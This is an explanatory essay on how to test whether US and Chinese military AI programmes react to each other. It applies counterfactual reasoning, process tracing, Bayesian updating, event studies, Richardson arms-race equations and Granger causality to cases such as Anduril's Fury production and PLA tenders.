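# How to Tell Whether US and Chinese Military AI Programmes Are Reactions to Each Other

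## What does it mean to say that one side's military AI is a reaction to the other's?

The United States and China are both buying and building artificial intelligence (AI) for their armed forces, from software that searches sensor data for ships to drones that fly beside a piloted fighter. Commentators often describe one country's programmes as a reaction to the other's. This is a claim about cause, and it must be stated precisely before it can be tested against evidence.

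China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Communist Party. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization in three stages: mechanization, which brought in modern machinery; informatization, which added networks and data; and intelligentization, which adds AI and other emerging technologies. Intelligentization includes the use of large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarize, translate and write code.

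The US Department of Defense is mainly a customer. It sets requirements, pays companies to design and build systems, and chooses among them. For example, the Air Force hired five companies in 2024 to work on its drone wingman, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Later that year it picked two of them, Anduril and General Atomics, to build test aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025).

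An April 2026 New York Times article covered the development of autonomous weapons, which *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes as an accelerating global race. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) recounts that China showed uncrewed ground vehicles, drones and autonomous jets that fly alongside piloted aircraft at a parade in September 2025. The following March, Anduril prepared to start building its Fury combat drone in Ohio, months ahead of schedule. The early start looks like a response to the parade, but it may not have been one.

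What the factory did was a reaction to the parade only if someone at the Pentagon or Anduril learned something from the parade that they did not already know or expect. This must have led them to make a different decision, and that decision must have changed what the factory did. The order of the two dates doesn't show that any of this happened.

### The missing comparison

In an action-reaction dynamic, one state's military move causes a rival to make a move that it otherwise would not have made, or would have made later, on a smaller scale or in a different form. This definition depends on a counterfactual, which is a statement about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Let Y(1) be what the second state does after the first state's move, and Y(0) what it would have done without that move. The reaction is the difference between the two. Only Y(1) happens, so anyone who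 claims a reaction is also making a claim about Y(0), usually without saying so.

Sometimes a rival makes no difference to what a country builds. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, pointed out that a country may expand its forces to help industry or reduce unemployment, or because it believes it needs them whatever other states do. His example was the United States Navy, which grew in the 1880s and 1890s for reasons apparently unrelated to any other power. If Huntington was right, the Americans would have built much the same ships had any one foreign fleet not existed.

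Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, gave the best-known statement of the opposite view in 1967. He said of nuclear forces that actions on either side, or even "realistically potential actions", "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), a post by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, presents this claim alongside replies to it. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, called the idea a "portentous tautology". His complaint is fair when people count every later purchase as a reaction to an earlier one, because then no purchase could disprove the idea. Harold Brown, defence secretary a decade after McNamara, observed that the Soviets built up both when the United States built up and when it slowed down. This is roughly a claim about Y(0), and it damages McNamara's view. But Brown described only the direction of change,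 and Soviet forces could still have grown faster in one case than in the other.

McNamara's "potential actions" raise a further difficulty. A state can respond to a weapon that it expects its rival to build. The counterfactual then has to remove whatever led the state to expect the weapon, which may be a speech or a research paper. A state can also respond to a capability that is less than it seems, because a defence ministry acts on what it believes about the rival, and a parade can change that belief without any change in the capability. China has shown off autonomous drones and "robot dogs" in public, but experts told Euronews, in *'AI is the key to global power status'* (2026), that nobody outside the country can be sure how advanced its military AI really is.

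Each side also needs a separate answer, because evidence that Washington reacts to Beijing is not evidence that Beijing reacts to Washington. The strategist Colin Gray thought that perceptions of Soviet programmes, "actual, anticipated, and possible", influenced American ones, but that the same principle was not a useful guide to Soviet behaviour. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) blamed American policy-makers for assuming that the other side worked as they did.

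### What a reaction can change

A rival's move can change whether a programme exists, when it starts or delivers, how big it is, or what it is designed to do. People who argue about whether a programme is a reaction often have different effects in mind, and the evidence can support one of these effects and count against another.

The parade might explain the timing of production at the Ohio factory, for example, but not why the drone wingman programme exists or how large it is planned to be. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards* quotes the service's secretary as saying in 2024 that it had announced its intention just over two years earlier, and an Air Force official was already describing plans for 1,000 aircraft in 2023. Anduril had promised its first products from July 2026, according to Defense One's *Anduril* (2026), and production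 started some months early. Other possible causes of the earlier start include the battlefield successes of drones in Ukraine and Iran, to which Reuters, in *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (2026), links the American military's growing interest in unmanned aircraft. Calling production a "countermove" could therefore mean at most that the parade brought forward by a few months a programme that was coming anyway, and nobody has yet shown that it did.

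It also matters whether the government or its supplier is reacting. Anduril has invested about $1 billion in the factory and wants a follow-on contract from the Air Force, according to Breaking Defense, in *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026). The company may be hurrying to impress the Air Force rather than to respond to China, although the Air Force may itself be in a hurry because of China.

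Gray argued that an action-reaction mechanism existed in the Soviet-American case, but at the very large and very small scales, and offered this as a rule of thumb for where to look. Big shifts in the American defence budget, such as the one during the Korean War, eventually affected the level of Soviet spending, and Soviet forces adapted their tactics to particular American weapons. Major Soviet programmes, which fell between these scales, mostly followed the five-year planning cycle.

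If the pattern carries over, reaction in military AI should show up in total effort and design details, but rarely in the decision to have a programme. It may not carry over entirely, because Gray was writing about missiles, which take many years to develop. Most of the Chinese purchases that Probasco and colleagues examined were small, and delivery was often due in three to six months. A buyer on that schedule could respond to news that a buyer bound by a five-year plan would have to ignore.

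### Imitation, countermeasure and acceleration

A reaction can take three forms. The first is imitation, in which a state acquires what its rival has. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how this usually happens. One state fields or demonstrates a new capability, and its rivals feel pressure to match it. The drone wingmen could be an example. If so, the dates suggest that China copied the United States, which had announced its programme more than three years before the parade. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of imitation, because engineers with the same technology and similar problems often build similar machines.

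A countermeasure is meant to defeat the rival's weapon and may look nothing like it. Probasco and colleagues found many PLA requests for technology to detect American ships and submarines, and others for ways to counter American space-based systems. This form of reaction tends to leave the clearest evidence in documents, because it is hard to request such technology without mentioning what it must detect or defeat.

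The remaining form of reaction is faster work on an existing programme, whose design may stay the same. Outsiders can detect the acceleration only if they have a record of the earlier schedule, which is why the July 2026 date matters in Anduril's case. They have no such record for much of what the PLA does.

A state may also respond to a rival's weapon without building anything. According to Gray, the Soviet Union dealt with Safeguard, an American missile defence system, through the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. So the lack of a matching weapon is weak evidence that a state ignored its rival's.

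### Reaction to the rival's AI, or to its ships and satellites

The PLA requests for AI submarine detection respond to the US Navy rather than to American AI. The Navy had submarines long before it had AI, and the PLA would want to find them even if the Pentagon had never bought any AI.

The American programme has the same structure. The Congressional Research Service attributes the need for drone wingmen to the cost of crewed fighters and to China's long-range missiles and sophisticated air defences, which make it harder for the Air Force to control the sky. It does not list Chinese AI as a reason. So the drones may well be a reaction to China but not to its AI.

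"Their military AI programmes are reactions to each other" can mean two things. The weaker reading is that each country uses AI to deal with the other's armed forces in general, and both sides' documents offer a good deal of support for this. The stronger reading is that one side's AI causes the other side's AI. Showing this requires evidence that the buyer had the rival's algorithms, autonomous systems or AI purchases in mind, and would have bought something else without them. The two readings can be hard to distinguish because an autonomous jet, for instance, is both AI and air power. A country can also react to AI with something other than AI. Probasco and colleagues, for example, urge Washington to meet Chinese AI-enabled sensing with deception and more resilient forces, neither of which has to involve AI.

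People dispute whether American AI companies speed up Chinese programmes when they work for the US military, and the answer depends largely on what the PLA is responding to. If it is responding to American military AI, a company that turns down a Pentagon contract might delay or shrink a Chinese programme. The refusal would have little effect if the PLA is responding to American ships and satellites.

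A third possibility is that Chinese military AI responds to American AI of any kind. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that the success of ChatGPT, a commercial product, set off Chinese anxiety about falling behind and about the security of the regime. The response Zeng describes was regulation of generative AI to preserve stability at home, rather than a weapons programme. But Kot (2025), in an Oxford thesis on the US-China AI race, argues that when a state cannot easily tell the civilian uses of a technology from the military ones, it has a motive to compete against both. If that is right, a company that does no military work could still alarm the PLA with its next public release.

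### Why a reaction is less than an arms race

A reaction can happen once and in one direction, whereas an arms race is a sustained, mutual and unusually fast military build-up between rivals. Huntington defined an arms race as a form of "reciprocal interaction", and thought that it required each state to be aware that its own arms policy depended on the other's. He also rejected the notion of a "general" arms race among many powers at once, which he thought was either a set of quarrels between pairs of states or not a self-conscious interaction.

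An "arms competition" falls between ordinary modernization and an arms race. Shkurti Özdemir (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'*, takes the term from the political scientist Barry Buzan. It describes states that adjust their weapons to each other's without the intensity that could lead to war. Action and reaction can occur in a competition as well as in a race. In Buzan's model, the process varies by degree in its magnitude, its timing and the states' awareness of it.

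Scholars have mostly declined to call AI rivalry as a whole an arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that this is mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon, and that scholars do allow for an arms race in its military applications. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts a separate claim, that the US and China are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability.

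None of these verdicts settles whether a particular Chinese tender or American contract was a reaction. Two countries can arm quickly at the same time for reasons of their own, which Kempkey and colleagues call "parallel modernization". A rivalry too slow and lopsided to be called a race can still contain reactions.

### Where traces of a reaction might appear

Outsiders can use five kinds of evidence. Tenders, the public notices in which a military unit invites bids, come closest to showing what a buyer wanted a system to do. American analysts call them requests for proposal, or RFPs, and a later contract award notice names the winner. Budgets indicate how large a programme is. Doctrinal writings, the books and articles in which officers work out how to fight, can show whether they had the rival's AI in mind and what they concluded from it. The timing of programmes can rule out some causes,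 as it does for the parade and the origin of the drone wingman. Official statements give the reasons governments are willing to state in public.

The available evidence on the two countries is uneven. Congress publishes its funding for the Air Force's drone wingmen to the nearest hundred thousand dollars. For the PLA, Probasco and colleagues used more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024, and those documents are no longer online.

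## What evidence would separate reaction from other causes?

China may have copied the idea of drone wingmen from the earlier American programme, or its officers and engineers may have arrived at it on their own. The dates would be the same either way. To tell which happened, an analyst needs to know what else makes states arm and what evidence each cause would leave.

Shkurti Özdemir summarizes Barry Buzan's three models of why states arm. In the action-reaction model, states arm because other states seem to threaten them. In the domestic structure model, the main pressure to arm comes from inside the country. Once a state has permanent military laboratories and arms factories, the people who run them have reasons to keep developing weapons, and the rival has less influence on what the state buys in a given year. In the technological imperative model, states arm to keep up as technology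 improves, often in civilian industry, because their weapons would otherwise go out of date.

If the reaction model is right, China built its drone wingmen because the United States was building some. If the domestic model is right, China built them because its aircraft makers and the officers who work with them wanted a new project. If the technological model is right, China built them because software for flying without a pilot had become good enough for any advanced air force to use.

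Buzan thought the models could be used together, with technological change as the setting in which the other two operate. For example, technological change makes states worry more about what a rival might have. According to a review of *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (1998), by Buzan and Eric Herring, the book tries to remove the technological determinism in Buzan's earlier version, which is the assumption that technology dictates what states build.

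*The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) quotes the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who thought histories of individual weapons had shown the action-reaction model to be "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". Senghaas believed states mostly follow the demands of their own armaments policies. Even if this is true of most weapons, a particular one could still be a reaction, so each case needs its own evidence.

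### Common shocks, and what each cause predicts

Buzan's models describe lasting pressures, but a single event can also push both countries at once. The war in Ukraine is one such shock, and the release of a capable new AI model, such as the one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, could be another. If both armed forces start buying cheap drones after watching the same war, the slower buyer will seem to be following the faster one.

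The table applies the four explanations to a Chinese programme that resembles an earlier American one. The same reasoning works with the countries exchanged.

| Cause | When the Chinese programme starts | What it looks like | Where else the change appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-reaction | After Chinese officials learn of the American programme | It copies or counters particular American features | Mainly in forces that would face the American system |
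| Domestic structure | When Chinese plans, budgets and company schedules allow | It suits what Chinese firms and services already make or want | In other programmes with the same backers |
| Technological imperative | Once the technology is good enough | It resembles designs in many countries | In countries that have no quarrel with the United States |
| Common shock | Soon after the event | It fits the lessons of the event | In most countries that paid attention to the event |

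All four explanations are consistent with the Chinese programme coming second and looking much like the American one, so these two facts cannot be used to tell which explanation is correct. This problem is called observational equivalence.

Two countries' arms spending can look the same whether or not they are reacting to each other. Suppose each spends 100 on arms. If each follows its own plan to spend 10% more every year, both will spend 110, then 121, then 133. If each instead decides to spend 10% more than its rival spent the year before, the figures will be exactly the same, and another fifty years of data would not distinguish the two cases. Smith points out that exponential growth can come from the Richardson equations, a mathematical model of two rivals who react to each other, but also from processes inside each country or from a third country that alarms both.

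An unexpected change in one country's spending would help separate the explanations. Suppose one country unexpectedly holds its spending at 110 for a second year. The other will still spend 133 the year after if it is following its own plan, but only 121 if it is reacting. The tests below are all ways to find cases like this, where the explanations lead to different predictions.

### Tests that can tell the causes apart

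A cause must come before its effect, so the order of events can show that a move was not a reaction. This test requires knowing when one side learned of the other's move and when it decided what to do, but outsiders usually have only the dates of announcements and parades.

The delay must also be plausible. A PLA unit that buys software for delivery in three to six months could respond to an American announcement within a year. If a new Chinese jet first flew two months after an American announcement, the timing would be evidence against a reaction, because nobody designs and builds a jet that quickly. Analysts should decide what delay they will accept before they look at the dates, because almost every programme follows some other programme if the window is long enough.

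If a state is reacting to how much its rival builds, a bigger move should bring a bigger response. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, so its target rose as those navies grew. A countermeasure doesn't need to match the rival's move in size, since a cheap jammer may be enough to defeat an expensive drone. A mismatch in size is therefore only weak evidence against a reaction.

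Similarities between two programmes are most useful as evidence of reaction when they involve details that engineers had no technical reason to choose. Any two drone wingmen will have wings, engines and sensors. But if a Chinese tender asked for the same odd combination of range, payload and number of drones per pilot as an American programme, the match would be less likely to be a coincidence. For a countermeasure, the equivalent evidence would be a jammer designed for the frequencies of one particular American radio link.

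A claim of reaction also needs proof that decision-makers knew of the rival's move before they decided. Such proof adds little when Washington has announced a programme publicly, because Chinese planners almost certainly know about it whether or not they care. It is more useful when the programme was secret.

Officials sometimes state in writing that they acted because of the rival's move. Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* counts such "confessions" among the typical evidence for tracing causes within a case. A confession's value as evidence depends on its audience. A general asking a legislature for money has a motive to mention the rival whatever the real reason for the request. An internal memo that brings a delivery date forward and gives the rival's programme as the reason is much better evidence, especially if an earlier memo contains the old date.

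An analyst can also run a placebo test, which means looking for the same change where a reaction should not have caused it. If PLA purchases of AI for drones rise after an American drone announcement, but purchases of AI for hospital paperwork rise just as much, a bigger budget or better software is a more likely cause than the announcement. Purchases by countries that do not regard the United States as a rival can also serve as a placebo. The test can mislead if an alarmed leadership responds by raising spending on everything, including hospitals.

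### Process tracing

To explain a single decision, researchers often use process tracing, a systematic search within one case for evidence that bears on competing explanations. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) suggests starting with a narrative or timeline, and stresses that each stage needs a good description before researchers try to explain the change from one to the next.

The early start of production at Anduril's Ohio factory is an example. The analyst would first write down the competing explanations. The parade may have alarmed the Air Force, which pressed Anduril to hurry, or Anduril may have hurried on its own to win the follow-on contract. The analyst would then record when Anduril set the July 2026 date, ordered machinery, hired workers and brought the start forward, work out what each explanation implies at each of these points, and check that against what happened.

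Collier describes four kinds of test, which differ in how much passing or failing should matter:

- A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to survive. If Anduril had already brought the start forward in August 2025, the parade in September cannot have been the reason. If it did so in October, the parade explanation survives, but so do others.
- A smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation that passes and does little harm to one that fails. A letter in which the Air Force asked for an earlier start because of the aircraft in the parade would be a smoking gun. Failing to find one would mean little, because the Air Force might not publish it.
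- A straw-in-the-wind test gives only a hint, such as an executive's remark about China in an interview.
- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Single tests this strong are rare in social science, though several weaker ones together can do the same job.

The same clue can be a smoking gun or only a hint, depending on how unusual it is. Collier's example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which a horse trainer was carrying a surgical knife when he died. The knife shows that he meant to harm the horse if it was extraordinary for a trainer to have one, but it is only a hint if this was a little odd. Likewise, whether a feature shared by two drones is a smoking gun depends on how many other drones have it, which an analyst can learn only by looking at drones from other countries.

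Effects outside the main chain of events, which Collier calls auxiliary outcomes, can also help. If the parade had alarmed the Air Force, it would probably have pressed both its suppliers of test aircraft, Anduril and General Atomics, to hurry. If only Anduril hurried, the more likely explanation is that it wanted a contract.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a belief

Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, warns that no test can make an explanation certain or impossible, since some evidence is always out of reach and some is wrong. Bennett recommends thinking in terms of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. If R is the claim of a reaction and E is the evidence, the theorem is:

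P(R given E) = P(R) × P(E given R) ÷ [P(R) × P(E given R) + P(not R) × P(E given not R)]

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this, and evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's mind. In Bennett's example, an explanation starts with a 40% probability, and the evidence has a 20% chance of turning up if the explanation is true and a 5% chance if it is false, which gives a ratio of 4. Finding the evidence raises the explanation's probability to 73%, while failing to find the evidence lowers that probability only to 36%.

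Suppose, for illustration, that China launches an average of three military AI programmes a year, at random times and regardless of what the United States does. The chance of at least one Chinese launch in the twelve months after a given American launch is then 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%. Suppose also that a launch in that period would be certain if China were reacting. Someone who thought a reaction 50% likely, and then saw a Chinese launch within the twelve months, should raise that estimate to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.95), or about 51%.

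A specific match is much stronger evidence. If a Chinese programme would share some unusual feature with the American one 60% of the time under reaction and 10% of the time otherwise, finding the match raises a 50% belief that the programme is a reaction to about 86%, and not finding it lowers that belief from 50% to about 31%.

A shorter window makes the timing only slightly more informative. A randomly timed Chinese launch has about a 53% chance of falling within three months of the American one. If reactions always came that fast, seeing a launch in that window would raise the probability that it was a reaction to 65%. If only half did, the probability would rise to 59%.

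The 86% figure is also correct only if the analyst chose the American programme in advance. An analyst who compares a Chinese programme with ten American ones, each with a 10% chance of an accidental match, will find at least one match 65% of the time even if China reacted to none of them. Finding a match then raises the probability that China reacted to one of the ten from 50% to only about 56%.

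Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Three such pieces, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a 50% belief to 89%. But three articles that repeat one official's remark count as one piece of evidence. As Bennett notes, evidence that fits a claim can lower its probability if it fits a competing explanation better. The jet that flew two months after the announcement is an example.

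The calculation requires alternatives that exclude each other, but several of Buzan's causes can operate at once. Bennett compares this with a sneeze, which may come from an allergy, a cold and a bright light together. An analyst can avoid the problem by comparing "the American launch made some difference" with "it made none", because exactly one of these is true however many other causes were at work.

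Some methodologists think that putting numbers on such judgements is impractical and gives a false sense of precision. Bennett replies that researchers make these assumptions anyway, and that using numbers makes them state what they are assuming, although in 2014 Bennett knew of no full-scale study that had done this. An expert on Chinese drones might well reject the 10% figure in the illustration above, but knowing that the conclusion depends on it would still tell the expert what to measure.

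### Event studies

Process tracing suits a single decision. With many observations over time, researchers can use an event study, which compares what happened after a dated event with what they would have expected without it. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, explains the method for share prices.

The researcher chooses an event and a period around it, the event window, in which to look for an effect on a share's price. An earlier period, the estimation window, shows how the share normally behaves. The researcher uses it to predict the share's return (the percentage change in its value) during the event window. The actual return minus the predicted return is the abnormal return. The researcher then tests whether the abnormal return is larger than chance would explain.

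MacKinlay's example sorts 600 earnings announcements from 30 large American companies by how far earnings differed from analysts' forecasts, because investors should respond only to news they did not expect. The same applies to military planners. An American launch that Chinese planners had long expected might produce no jump in their purchases, even if the programme as a whole worried them.

The prediction usually adjusts for movements in the stock market as a whole, which is how the method accounts for common shocks. In a study of tenders, the total number of PLA tenders for AI could be used in place of the market. Suppose the PLA normally issues 200 AI tenders a month, 10 of them for drones. After an American drone announcement, it issues 400, of which 32 are for drones. Drones normally make up 5% of the total, so 20 of the 32 would be expected and only 12 are abnormal. A simple before-and-after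 comparison would attribute 22 drone tenders to the announcement. Adjusting for the total would remove part of the reaction, however, if the announcement had increased AI purchases of every kind.

Event studies work less well for arms than for shares. Share prices can move within minutes, but a ministry may take a year to respond, and a year-long window includes other events. *Event Studies*, a chapter in an online data analysis textbook, explains that when other news overlaps the window, the study shows only that something changed in that period, not what caused it. There are also few events to study. MacKinlay cautions that one or two firms can heavily influence the results when a study has few observations, and here there are only two countries.

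A useful check is to look for apparent effects before the event. *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models* (Miller, 2023) describes this check as a type of placebo test. If drone tenders were already climbing faster than other AI tenders six months before the American announcement, the announcement probably did not start the climb.

### When the reaction seems to come first

That check fails if Chinese officials learned of the American programme six months early, perhaps from a budget document, a research contract or a spy. Their purchases would then rise before the announcement even though they were reacting to the programme. MacKinlay suggests examining the period before an event because investors may have got the news early.

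An event study assumes that nobody acted in advance and that, without the event, the series would have moved in parallel with whatever the researcher compares it with. Sun and Shapiro warn in *Linear Panel Event Studies* that researchers cannot tell a failure of one assumption from a failure of the other. A rise in Chinese purchases before the event could mean that China reacted to a rumour, or that it would have bought more anyway.

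Secrecy can make events appear to have happened in the reverse order. For example, the United States might start a secret programme in 2020, and Chinese intelligence might find out in 2021. China might then start its own version in 2022 and parade it in 2023, before Washington announces the original in 2024. Anyone who relied on public dates would conclude that the Americans had copied the Chinese.

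A cause must come before its effect, but the relevant dates are when officials learned of the other country's programme and when they decided on their own, rather than when governments announced them. People who claim that a state reacted to a programme before it was announced should have separate evidence that the state already knew about it, such as a Chinese military article that discusses the American programme before the Chinese purchases began. Otherwise they can always suppose an earlier leak, and no date could count against their claim.

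Secrecy also makes a failed search weaker evidence that a country didn't react, especially for China. Suppose that if Washington had reacted to a Chinese move, there would be a 60% chance of finding a public record that gave the move as the reason, against 6% if it had not reacted. For Beijing, suppose the corresponding chances are 5% and 0.5%. The likelihood ratio is 10 in both cases, so finding such a record would raise the probability of a reaction from 50% to 91% for either country. Finding nothing would lower it from 50% to 30% for Washington but only to 49% for Beijing. A researcher who finds many American reactions and few Chinese ones therefore can't conclude from the count that the Americans react more.

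## What happened when earlier arms races were tested with numbers?

Researchers have tried since the First World War to measure how strongly rival states react to each other's weapons. Most have used a model that, as Smith recounts, the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson published in 1919. For many rivalries they had decades of budgets from both sides, which nobody has for military AI, but few of the tests found the reaction that the model describes.

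### Richardson's equations

The model describes how the arms of two countries, A and B, change over time. If x is A's level of arms and y is B's, then:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is how fast A's arms are growing. The term ky is A's reaction to B. The more arms B has, the faster A builds, and k sets how much faster. The term −ax slows A down, which Richardson attributed to the fatigue and expense of maintaining its existing forces. The constant g, which he called grievance, pushes A to arm however much B has, or to disarm if A is content and g is negative. In the second equation, l, b and h play the same parts for B.

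A reacts to B if k is above zero, and B reacts to A if l is above zero. Everything else that makes A arm goes into g, including old quarrels with B. If x counted only China's military AI and y only America's, Chinese AI bought to find American submarines would add to g and leave k unchanged.

At equilibrium neither country's arms are changing, so both left sides are zero. The first equation then gives x = (ky + g)/a and the second gives y = (lx + h)/b. Substituting each into the other gives:

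x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

This works unless ab equals kl. The equilibrium is stable, meaning that arms return to it after a disturbance, when ab is greater than kl. To see why, suppose B adds one unit of arms. A eventually adds k/a units in response, and B then adds kl/ab units in response to those. If kl/ab is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the increases die out. If it is above 1, each round is bigger and both countries' arms keep growing.

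*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, derives the condition formally. The distance from equilibrium over time is a mix of two exponentials whose rates solve λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both rates are always real, and they add up to −(a + b) and multiply to ab − kl. The distance shrinks to zero only when both rates are negative, which requires ab to be greater than kl.

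### A worked case

Suppose a and b are both 0.5 per year, and g and h are both 10. The table shows the levels at which arms settle when k and l are 0.3 or zero, and the levels after h rises from 10 to 14, perhaps because B has quarrelled with a third country.

| Who reacts | A and B at first | A and B after h rises |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (k = l = 0) | 20 and 20 | 20 and 28 |
| Only A (k = 0.3, l = 0) | 32 and 20 | 36.8 and 28 |
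| Both (k = l = 0.3) | 50 and 50 | 57.5 and 62.5 |

Mutual reaction makes arms two and a half times as high as they would otherwise be. But an outsider who sees both countries at 50 can't infer this, because two countries that ignored each other would also settle at 50 if g and h were both 25. The outsider can learn more by watching what happens after h rises. B then builds up for reasons unrelated to A, so A's arms change only if A is reacting to B.

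The response is slow, though. When both countries react, A's arms eventually rise by 7.5, but by only about 0.4 in the first year and 2.2 in the first three years. A researcher with three years of data would miss most of the reaction.

If k and l are 0.6 instead, kl (0.36) exceeds ab (0.25), so arms levels never stabilise. Two countries that start at 20 reach about 226 ten years later. When kl exceeds ab, two heavily armed countries will race even if both are content and g and h are negative. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness, which the model represents with k and l.

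The result also depends on what each country responds to. If A reacts to the gap between B's arms and its own, the reaction term becomes K(y − x), and A's own arms slow its buildup through K as well as a. If B reacts in the same way, with coefficient L, the system is stable when (a + K)(b + L) is greater than KL, which is always true. Richardson thought this version was inadequate because arms races do occur.

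### Richardson's own test

Richardson compared the model with the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side, and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, from 1909 to 1913. To keep things simple, he assumed that the two alliances had the same coefficients, so that k = l and a = b. He also allowed for the goodwill that came from trade between them, which he treated as constant. Leaving that constant aside, adding the two equations gives:

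d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

A plot of the yearly increase in total spending against the total should then be a straight line. The four countries' spending rose from £199.2 million to £289.0 million, in yearly steps of £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million. The four points lay close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 per year, which Richardson called a "marvelously good fit".

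This is weak evidence of reaction, because the slope estimates k − a rather than k. If a is positive, as Richardson assumed, k must be more than 0.73. But the line would be the same if k were zero and a were −0.73. That would mean each alliance's own arms led it to build more, perhaps because arms makers gained influence as they expanded.

Adding up the budgets also hides which country changed its spending. German spending fell slightly between 1909 and 1911 while French spending rose by 17%, and then German spending jumped by 40% in 1913. Germany may have been catching up with France and Russia, but the total doesn't show that most of the 1913 increase was German.

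### Why budgets that rise together prove little

Later researchers had longer series, but length doesn't help to tell whether two countries are reacting to each other if both budgets grow steadily. Fitting Richardson's equations to such budgets doesn't help either. Suppose A spends 100 on arms and B spends 30, and each raises its budget by 7% a year because its own economy is growing that fast. B's budget is always 30% of A's, so the two are perfectly correlated even though neither country is reacting to the other.

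A yearly version of Richardson's first equation fits these figures perfectly with the true values, k = 0 and a = −0.07. It fits equally well with k = 1 and a = 0.23, because y is always 0.3x, and 0.3 − 0.23 is also 0.07. Any other pair of values for which 0.3k − a = 0.07 fits equally well.

Real budgets are less smooth, and researchers can use the irregularities. *The Prisoners' Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race* (Smith, Sola and Spagnolo, 2000) sets out the usual regression. The researcher tries to explain the change in A's spending this year by B's spending last year, A's spending last year, other known influences and a random error. If the effect of B's spending clearly differs from zero, A seems to be reacting to B.

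### Granger causality and cointegration

In a Granger test, the researcher first forecasts country A's spending from its own past values, then adds country B's past values and checks whether the forecasts improve by more than chance would explain. If they do, B's spending "Granger-causes" A's, meaning that it helps predict it. The researcher then repeats the test with the countries swapped, and may find a link in both directions, in one or in neither.

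The term "Granger causality" is misleading, because one thing can Granger-cause another by helping to predict it, without affecting it. Dunne and Smith (2010) point out in *Military Expenditure and Granger Causality* that weather forecasts Granger-cause the weather. Similarly, if China armed because it expected an American build-up, Chinese spending would Granger-cause American spending.

The test can also miss a real reaction. It measures only whether a rival's past figures improve the forecast, so it may find nothing if a country matches its rival within the same budget year. A significant result also doesn't show whether the country built up or cut its forces when its rival expanded, since either response would pass the test.

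Cointegration is a long-run relationship between two series that each wander without returning to a fixed level. The series are cointegrated if some combination of them does keep returning to one. For example, A's spending might drift up and down over the decades but always come back to about twice B's. Whenever the ratio moves away from that level, at least one country's spending must adjust to restore it, so cointegration implies Granger causality in at least one direction. Researchers can also estimate which country adjusts, which helps when asking separately whether Washington reacts to Beijing and whether Beijing reacts to Washington.

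However, two countries' spending can pass both tests even if neither is reacting to the other, because both may be following something else. Suppose that both countries' AI spending follows the progress of commercial AI, with some random variation in each. The two series will then be cointegrated, and each will help to predict the other because each is a rough measure of that progress.

### Twelve pairs of rivals

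Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, applied causality tests to twelve pairs of spending series commonly described as arms races, to find out why Richardson's model had so seldom fitted the data. The two sides might not have been racing, or they might have been racing in a way that the equations did not capture. The results supported both explanations. In most pairs, each side's spending was independent of the other's. In the rest, spending was linked, but the data still did not support Richardson's equations.

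Independence here means that the rival's past spending did not noticeably improve the forecast. The countries could still have reacted to each other in what they bought, since a state can switch from bombers to missiles without spending more. But the finding shows that a well-known rivalry is not enough to show that two countries' budgets are linked. *Arms races in the developing world* (2002) reported similarly mixed results from causality tests on rival countries. Some countries' spending seemed to reflect an arms race, while other supposed rivals spent independently of each other.

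### Greece and Turkey

The hostility between Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, has attracted a great deal of research. Regressions on their military spending tended to give reactions with the wrong sign, or results that changed with small details such as how the data were defined. Smith, Sola and Spagnolo therefore tried a different method. They modelled each country as choosing every year between spending a high or a low share of national output on its armed forces, and used data from 1958 to 1997 to estimate how likely each was to switch.

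The low share was about 4.4% for Greece and 3.9% for Turkey, and the high share about 6.5% and 5.3%. Smith and colleagues then tested whether either country played tit-for-tat, doing each year what the other had done the year before. They rejected this for both countries, but did not reject the hypothesis that each country switched without regard to the other's level. Both countries tended to stay at their current level. In any year, Greece had about a 95% chance of staying at either level, while Turkey had a 93% chance of staying low and an 86% chance of staying high. Smith and colleagues thought political and bureaucratic inertia explained this better than reaction to the other country did.

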